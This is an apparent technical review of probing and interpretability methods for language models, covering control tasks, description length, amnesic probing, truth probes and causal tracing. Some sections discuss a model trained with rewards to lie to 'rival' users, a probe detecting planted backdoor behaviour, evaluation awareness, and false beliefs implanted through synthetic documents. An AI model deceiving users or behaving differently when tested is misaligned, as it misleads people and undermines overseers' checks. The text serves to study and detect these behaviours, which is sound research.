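The largest probe predicts random tags almost as accurately as real ones. It may therefore have memorised the real tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on them is poor evidence about the layer. The linear probe is much worse at memorising, but it still scores 71.2 per cent on random tags. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and greatly increased the probe's selectivity, which is the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags. Dropout, which randomly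 switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it mostly didn't help.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The whole gain comes from the control task, where accuracy fell from 71.2 per cent on the first layer to 65.2 per cent on the second. The second layer's higher selectivity shows that words are harder to identify there, not that parts of speech are easier to read. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

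Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn the random tags, but the layer helps by encoding which word is present, which weakens their method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48 per cent on random tags. Measured by selectivity, it would have ranked last among the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the real and control tasks differ in more than whether the network could have learned them. The real task sometimes requires context, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control task a word always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise it. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to measure the gain over a simpler description of the input. The choice may not matter much in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*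 (2020) found that the two criteria largely agreed on parts of speech in English, French and Spanish.

### How much a probe has to learn

A probe's accuracy measures how well it performs after training but not how much training it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by using the probe to compress the labels. In their setup, Alice has a layer's activations and the correct labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

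In the version that is easier to use, called the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, with blocks that grow until they cover the whole data set. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks $B_1,\dots,B_S$ and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

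$$L=n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{j=2}^{S}\,\sum_{w\in B_j}\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_w\mid h_w),$$

where $h_w$ and $y_w$ are the activations and the label of word $w$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$. If the layer makes parts of speech obvious, a probe learns them from a few examples and the message is short. A probe that memorises must meet each word before it can predict its tag, so the message is long. The other version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly.

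Voita and Titov tested ELMo's word-embedding layer, which comes before the model has combined any words with their neighbours. A large probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), so selectivity would have been negative. The description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length is therefore more dependable than selectivity, which works well only with a suitable probe.

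The saving cannot exceed the mutual information between activations and labels, and it also depends on how easily a probe can learn to extract that information.

A short message doesn't prove that training put the property in the layer. Voita and Titov also tested a version of ELMo that kept its word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them. With the online code, sending the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits using the embeddings, 294 using the first random layer and 192 using the first trained layer. Compared with the embeddings, the random layer therefore saved 168 kilobits and the trained layer saved 270, presumably because even random weights mix in some information about neighbouring words.

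The two codes don't always agree. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly shorter with random weights than with trained ones (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits). The online code was longer with random weights (65 kilobits) than with trained ones (55 kilobits).

A control task can rule out memorisation as the only reason a probe succeeded, and description length can do so without a search for the right probe. Neither method can rule out that the probe relies on something only correlated with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Neither method provides evidence that the network uses what the probe finds.

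### Properties the network didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then probed the networks for tense on sentences in both tenses. For one design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after ordinary training on the same amount of data, where chance is 50 per cent. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

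Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random embeddings and trained the same design on the full data, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. A probe can thus detect information that came from pretrained embeddings and that the network never needed for its own task.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses a property by removing the property and seeing whether the model got worse. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection, which involves training a linear probe on the activations, deleting the directions it relied on, training a new probe on what remains, and repeating this until no probe beats guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

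On BERT's last layer, deleting 264 directions that carried broad part-of-speech categories reduced the accuracy of its word predictions from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while deleting 264 random directions reduced it only to 89.7 per cent. A probe could tell whether a word ended a phrase with 83.1 per cent accuracy, against 58.5 per cent for guessing, but deleting that property slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the damage from deletion, although with so few properties only a very high correlation would have been distinguishable from chance.

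These experiments have two weaknesses. Deleting grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. The result for phrase endings depended on the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, deleting phrase endings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. BERT therefore seems to use phrase endings a little, at least under those conditions.

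### What one deleted direction leaves behind

Many later studies used a quicker test than amnesic probing. They deleted only the direction of a single probe, $\hat w$, by replacing $h$ with $h-(h\cdot\hat w)\hat w$, and ran the network. If accuracy fell sharply, they concluded that the network needed the property, and if accuracy stayed the same, they concluded that it didn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether the deletion had removed the property.

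Jiang used three tasks in which a simple rule gives the correct state at every step. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In $S_3$, it follows a series of rearrangements of three objects and reports which of the six possible orders they are in. In Dyck, it reads brackets and reports how many are currently open, up to ten. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task, with four random seeds each, for a total of 60 networks. One kind was a transformer, the design behind most language models. The other four, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU, update a running state as they read.

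Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the activations, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Both probes had an accuracy of 1.000 in a transformer on Dyck, and accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 in Mamba on Parity.

For example, suppose a layer holds the answer $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$. The original probe now fails, but a newly trained one can read the second copy perfectly. Accuracy collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The layer still contains $y$ in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs $y$.

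Jiang's conclusion that a large drop in accuracy is as uninformative as no drop seems a little too strong. On Dyck, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, while deleting random directions along which the activations varied by a similar amount barely changed it. The network was evidently relying on something along the probe's direction, so a large drop is still evidence that the network uses the property, in the sense of "used" that matters here. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the property, because other copies of it remain.

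Deleting a probe's direction can also have no measured effect because of how researchers calculate the direction. They often rescale activations before training a probe, and converting the probe back to the original scale can give a direction along which the activations barely vary. In a larger pretrained Mamba on Parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.02 per cent.

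### Deleting the whole subspace

Jiang then repeated the full procedure of Elazar and colleagues, removing up to 100 of each layer's 128 directions. On Parity and $S_3$, deleting one direction had cost at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set cost between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, and deleting random sets of the same size cost at most 3.9 per cent. Representations that had looked unused now looked essential. Four of the fifteen combinations show how strong the evidence is:

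| Task and network | Layer | Probe accuracy left (chance) | Loss, probe's directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | Last | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | Last | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| $S_3$, transformer | Last | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Dyck, transformer | First | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

In the LSTM, a new probe could still read parity with 86 per cent accuracy after 100 deletions, so by Jiang's criterion the network's collapse doesn't show that it depended on parity. Probe accuracy fell to chance within the limit in every run for only three of the fifteen combinations. Two of these, both with Mamba-2, lost almost all their task performance. The third, Mamba on Parity, lost 46 per cent on average, and in one run the network still solved the task perfectly well after complete deletion. Parity may have survived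 in that run in a form that no linear probe can read.

Another reason for caution about Parity and $S_3$ is that, in most of these networks, the state first became readable in the last layer, so Jiang deleted it there. Normally, only a rescaling and a linear output layer follow, and the output layer works much like a linear probe. If no linear probe can find the answer at that point, the output layer is unlikely to find it either. The Dyck results are more informative in this respect because they come from earlier layers, but no deletion on Dyck was complete. The best evidence on Dyck comes from deleting only 32 directions, which removed 83 per cent of the transformer's accuracy above chance, compared with 4 per cent for random directions.

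Jiang's more secure finding is that a new probe can usually recover the property after a single direction is deleted. Checking this requires training one more probe. The experiments are also a reason for caution about layer profiles. In Pythia-160M, a twelve-layer language model that Jiang fine-tuned on Dyck, probe accuracy was highest in the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier. The two peaks were also in different layers in the other pretrained models Jiang tested on Dyck.

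### Steering without decoding

Changing a network's activations can also change its output when researchers can't read the answer from those activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task. To make one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged a layer's activations over 15 prompts that included worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without any. Adding a multiple of the result to the activations on a new prompt can make the model name the capital without examples.

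Nadaf decoded answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to activations from an earlier layer. The lens has no trained parameters, so it can't memorise anything. Nadaf counted decoding as successful if the right token was among the lens's top ten for more than 10 per cent of examples at some layer, and steering as successful if the model was right more than 10 per cent of the time. Nadaf expected to find cases in which decoding succeeded but steering failed. Among 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this happened in 3, while steering succeeded and decoding failed in 10. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital 88 per cent of the time, but the lens's success rate never exceeded 5.6 per cent.

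Nadaf proposes that a function vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. This fits the finding that steering works best well before the layers where the lens can read an answer. It also makes the dissociation less surprising, because the vector adds an instruction, while the lens is used to read an answer.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in the model's output, which for capitals was up to five tokens long. The lens had to find the answer's first token immediately after the prompt, so a model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the first test and could fail the second. When Nadaf applied the lens to Llama's activations after steering, it still found the capital in at most 7.8 per cent of cases. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's next-token prediction.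 If the measurement included that layer, the capital usually wasn't the steered model's next token.

A version of the lens with a small trained correction for each layer closed only one gap, out of 14 in that analysis compared with 10 in the main one. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units closed five of the 10. The clearest case was the task of giving a word's first letter, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The probe found the letter for 91.2 per cent of words, compared with 34.6 per cent for a control probe trained on shuffled answers and 8.1 per cent for the lens, so the letter was present in a form the lens couldn't read.

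### When a probe finds nothing

Nadaf calls the remaining five cases invisible to every decoder in the study, which is only as convincing as the larger probe's failures. Nadaf trained it on 1,272 combinations of model, task and layer. In 591 of them it fitted its training data, with the right answer among its top ten at least 95 per cent of the time. On new inputs, 165 of these probes generalized, which Nadaf defines as at least 50 per cent, and 426 did not, with scores below 10 per cent. (The two groups add up to 591, so apparently no probe scored in between.)

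Nadaf takes the 426 as a warning against trusting success on training data, but they are also a reason to be careful with negative results. Each task had fewer than 100 different inputs, the probe was trained on 80 per cent of them, and each activation consisted of several thousand numbers. With so many numbers and so few inputs, a probe can fit the training examples with a rule unrelated to the task, even if the layer also contains the answer. Its failure on new inputs then shows only that training didn't find the right rule.

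In Nadaf's results for the base version of Mistral-7B, the lens found the past tense of a verb in 100 per cent of cases and the larger probe in none. In 19 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the lens succeeded at least half the time and the probe less than 10 per cent of the time. This is probably because the probe had to choose from the model's entire vocabulary, and in tasks like the past-tense one, most of the correct answers for new inputs never appeared in the probe's training data. The lens already has the model's own output weights for those words.

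The control task doesn't fix this problem. On naming an object's colour, the larger probe scored 82 to 88 per cent and the control probe 88 to 99 per cent, so Nadaf rightly refused to count the colour as decoded. But the task has only about eight colours, and ten guesses can include them all. The control probe would have done well whatever the layer contained, so the test couldn't have detected the colour even if the layer contained it. Three of the five "invisible" cases are from this task.

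A negative result is stronger evidence if the same procedure succeeds on a similar property that the layer is known to contain. Reporting the probe's accuracy on its training data also helps explain the failure. A probe that can't fit its training examples may be too simple for the way the layer encodes the property. If it fits them but fails on new inputs, it probably needs more data or fewer parameters.

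### What a well-controlled probe supports

Suppose a linear probe at layer 3 of the imagined six-layer network from the first section reads a landmark's city correctly, even for landmarks outside the probe's training set. Suppose also that the probe needs few examples, does much worse when the cities are shuffled, and fails on a copy of the network with random weights. Together, these results would support the claim that training the network made the city easy to read from layer 3 on prompts like those tested.

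For some purposes, it is enough that a classifier can read the property from a layer. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that detected when a model was acting on a planted backdoor, with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a detector has to be reliable, but it doesn't matter whether the model uses the signal.

The same probe would pass the same tests at layer 5, where the output no longer depends on the information the probe reads. To tell the two layers apart, a researcher must delete the city from each, train a new probe to confirm that it is gone, and compare the damage with that from random deletions of the same size. Finding that the city first becomes readable at layer 2 would suggest where the fact is stored but not prove it, because in a real network attention could have brought the city to that token from somewhere else.

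## Probes for what a model holds true

Researchers can check a probe for the Space Needle's city against a map, but a probe for what the model itself holds true is harder to check because the model may be wrong about the facts. Its answers may also conflict with what it has learned, for example when it repeats a common misconception or copies mistakes in its prompt. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) set that question aside because their purposes require only that something in a model's weights leads to consistently successful predictions.

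High accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects what the model holds true. For ordinary statements, what the model holds true usually coincides with what is true, what most people say and what the prompt asks for, so a probe that tracks any one of these will be accurate. Labelled examples don't solve the problem, because the labels record what researchers hold true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but not how a given model would label it or whether the model's training data mentioned Bissau.

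### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for each.
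2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p_i^+$ for "Yes" and $p_i^-$ for "No", by minimising

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big).$$

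The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy this, so the second term is added, which shrinks as the smaller probability approaches 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Neither term depends on the right answer. The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true", so in their tests Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

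Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on labels 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to try to make the models' answers less accurate without affecting the probe. In the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This is what one would expect if the probe measured what the model holds true rather than what it outputs. But the wrong examples didn't make most of the other models' answers less accurate, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

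### A planted feature with the same loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the loss, which contradicts the method's assumption that few features besides truth do. For example, suppose $h$ is 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has a loss of zero, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The probe is perfect by the method's standard, even though its output doesn't depend on whether the answers are true.

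The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such a property or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the method had to classify as positive or negative. They then trained 50 probes, differing only in their random starting points, on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and a substantial number of the probes predicted the added word perfectly. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also found the added word. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the activations still carried information about the review, but the unlabelled methods had found whatever feature was most prominent.

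In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than a representation of Alice's view.

The loss seems to have contributed little to the original results either. PCA does not require probabilities to add up to 1, yet its predictions agreed with those of contrast-consistent search more than their accuracies alone would explain. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an earlier calculation that a PCA method was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as contrast-consistent search on the original data. The original results probably depended mostly on the pairs of opposite answers.

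The method has stayed in use. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledged that the most prominent feature left after step 2 may not be knowledge. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still trained its probes with the same two terms.

The loss also doesn't allow for statements about which a model has no information. Such a statement and its negation should both get low probabilities, but probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05 would give a loss above 0.81. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained separate probes for true, false and neither, and applied them to 16 models. They found that the models don't encode truth and falsehood as mirror images, and that statements in the third group produce a distinct signal. That group consists of sentences with invented words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so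 the signal could partly reflect unfamiliar words.

### When two targets coincide

Training on labels prevents a probe from settling on "Banana", but it can leave a subtler ambiguity, which Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied with a simple game. The prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user then asks for it, claiming to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. There are only four cases:

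| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same in both ally rows, so training the probe to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other, and the data don't determine which one the probe measures. More ally conversations wouldn't help, and neither would high selectivity, since the layer could contain both. Training only on rivals would leave the same ambiguity with the sign reversed. In general, no fit can tell the two apart if the prescribed answer is always a fixed function of the truth in the training data, but no such function holds across all four rows.

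The two readings make opposite predictions about rivals. The labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are opposites there, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. A truth AUROC far below chance is therefore also a high AUROC for the prescribed answer, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals about a secret bit every time. The prompt in each conversation assigned one letter to 0 and another to 1, so the letter the model was supposed to give varied independently of the value it was supposed to report. At the last layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, across three separately trained models. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The bit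 was therefore still easy to read at that layer, although the results from the ally-only probes had made it seem missing.

The ally-trained probes didn't always measure the prescribed answer. They scored 0.815 for the truth in a version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.969 in Mistral-7B, both of which had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In several models that lied more consistently, the probes predicted the truth perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. The ambiguity in the labels explains why the probes can reverse, but doesn't predict when they will.

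Jayabahu acknowledges several limits. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, and no comparison used equal numbers of examples. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Training on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of deception, which researchers may not have. All the main experiments use a single game with one-letter answers.

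The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the input. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe was detecting something the model had computed. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the most striking result still depends on a stated bit.

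The perfect score also does not show that the model used the information. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the model that always lied, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### How far a direction depends on its prompt

Even with suitable labels, a researcher has to choose among many possible wordings for the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers usually find a direction for it by taking a layer's average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting its average activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use.

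Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs and put the same task text inside each. He compared the resulting directions in ten models using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from the same pair of framings, calculated on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Random directions in a layer with thousands of activations would be almost perpendicular, so the framings do share something. But only 27.3 per cent of the variation in the directions was common to all of them, and nearly all the rest was specific to one framing or the other.

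The choice of framings can change a study's conclusions. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the usual score for evaluation awareness was positive for 21 pairs of framings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the correlation is positive, and both results fall within this range. A correlation over four models is weak evidence, but the trend for a given pair was similar on separate halves of the test items, and both signs also appeared in two other model families.

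Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choice of method. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variation. With one pair of framings, the reliability of comparisons between models was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, so adding framings would improve comparisons between models more than adding items. The exact figures are less certain, because the reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three model families.

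These measurements concern evaluation awareness, not truth. Researchers construct many truth directions with the same subtraction, so those directions could have the same problem, but Noël's experiments don't show how large it would be.

Truth probes provide more direct evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues improved the accuracy of methods that use no labels on Chinchilla by telling the model to interpret each question literally. They argue that this instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. That seems slightly too strong, because an instruction could also change what the model computes about the question.

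Jayabahu separated changes in the probe from changes in the model by giving Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals, with the weights unchanged. When he trained a new probe on ally conversations for each instruction, the probes' AUROCs for identifying the truth in rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he applied a single probe, trained under a separate reference instruction, to all 14, the range was 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the new probe and the fixed one were both perfectly accurate on unseen ally conversations, but their AUROCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986. Most of the difference came from retraining the probe, though someone who saw only the new probes' results might conclude that the instruction had reversed the model's representation of truth.

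Keeping a probe fixed isn't always better than training a new one, because a fixed probe can fail when the information has moved. Directions fitted when the prompt stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. However, a new probe can also differ from the original because it has learned something else.

### Beliefs implanted by training

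Researchers can plant a false belief in a model and see whether a truth probe responds. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with claims such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried a persuasive prompt asserting the claim, without fine-tuning.

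They then trained a linear probe on unrelated true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Both the documents and the prompt usually succeeded, except with the most implausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The probe gave high scores to both the prompted and the fine-tuned models. But when Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the claim, the prompted models often gave it up, while the fine-tuned ones usually kept it.

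The probe may be detecting what the context treats as true. In its training statements, this matches general knowledge, just as the secret bit matches the prescribed answer for allies. Or the probe may have correctly identified the model's view under the original prompt, and the challenge then changed that view. In either case, a high score isn't good evidence that the model will keep the belief in a different conversation.

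Slocum and colleagues also devised a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 topics. On the remaining topic, the probes usually classified an implanted falsehood as false. However, they classified the most plausible falsehoods implanted through the documents as true, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

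Recognising a falsehood in this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The implanted true facts were meant to stop the probe from merely detecting synthetic training, but they couldn't rule out every difference. Slocum and colleagues examined one of the probes with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected a trace of how the model learned the claim.

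### Probe drift

Fine-tuning also changes the activations that a probe reads. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) checked for this while studying a side effect of synthetic documents. After training on documents about an invented company and its AI model, models also began to treat unrelated made-up names, such as Orrenhaus Labs, as real. The paper's remedy, grafting, trains an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and adds the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant.

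Nutter and colleagues fitted linear probes to the unmodified assistant, using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts. The probes perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones, but they had been trained on those same statements. The researchers therefore also trained probes on three of the four topics and tested them on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B, though the worst result for Qwen was 0.615.

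They then applied the original probes to the fine-tuned models, using statements such as "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world". As a second measure, they asked the models directly whether each thing was real and recorded the probability of that answer. The results for Qwen, averaged over four sets of documents, were as follows (the direct questions cover a sample of 40 real and 40 made-up names):

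| Qwen3-14B | Real, probe (%) | Made-up, probe (%) | Real, asked (%) | Made-up, asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 45 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| Grafting | 67 | 48 | 90.9 | 22.8 |
| Training the assistant directly | 60 | 50 | 91.5 | 60.1 |

Both measures show that grafting did less damage, but they differ on what the damage was. On the probe, the main change was that real things scored as less real, whereas in the model's answers, real things were unaffected and made-up ones became much more credible. The probe's percentages are also hard to take literally, since it gave a 45 per cent chance of being real to names the model had never seen. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that converting a linear probe's score to a number between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability.

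Probe drift could explain part of the disagreement. To measure it, Nutter and colleagues tested the same probes on ordinary factual statements after fine-tuning. In chat format with no system prompt, the AUROC for Qwen fell from 0.978 to 0.949 with grafting and to 0.899 with direct training. The AUROC for telling real things from fictional and made-up ones fell further, from 0.84 to 0.75 with grafting and to 0.65 with direct training.

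Drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among the four directly trained Qwen models, the probe that had drifted most on ordinary facts (to 0.835) was also the best at distinguishing real things from the rest. If drift were the main cause, one would expect the opposite, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

In Llama, direct training reduced the gap between the probe's average scores for real and made-up things from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points, while the AUROC for separating real things from all the others fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so training had mostly pushed the scores closer together without reordering them. When Nutter and colleagues asked the trained model directly, the probability it gave to made-up things being real rose from 21 to 71 per cent. The distinction could still be decoded from the activations, but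 it had much less effect on the model's answers.

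## Causal tracing and the editing of facts

A probe can show that information has reached a layer, but not which weights supplied it. The best-known attempt to trace a fact back to its weights, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, combined causal tracing with editing. Causal tracing looks for activations that restore the right answer after the network has lost it. Editing then rewrites the weights behind those activations to test whether the fact changes. Many later methods for editing facts in models build on this paper.

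### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing runs the network three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the network reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, so the network can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
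3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the activations at one token and layer with those from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If $p$ is the probability of the right answer in each run, the result is

$$\text{fractional tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means that restoring the activations made no difference, and 1 means that it returned the answer's probability to its clean-run value. For GPT-J, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring some activations at the end of "Needle" raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.462 (an invented figure), the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5, or half of the probability lost to the noise.

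The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. One feed-forward block usually adds too little to restore an answer, so researchers restore the blocks in several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten. A result for "layer 6" may therefore cover layers 4 to 8.

The original study traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only what the feed-forward blocks added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Effects were also strong in the last layers at the end of the prompt, but the model is about to give its answer there.

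Like ablation, restoring a layer's activations can't distinguish layer 2 of the imagined six-layer network, which stores the fact, from layer 3, which only passes it on. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions is more informative, since the block in layer 3 adds nothing about landmarks. The researchers also restored activations while holding the feed-forward blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so that effect had depended on the feed-forward blocks above them. This is fairly good evidence that those blocks do something necessary for recall, but they might only convert information that another part of the network supplied.

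### Rewriting one layer

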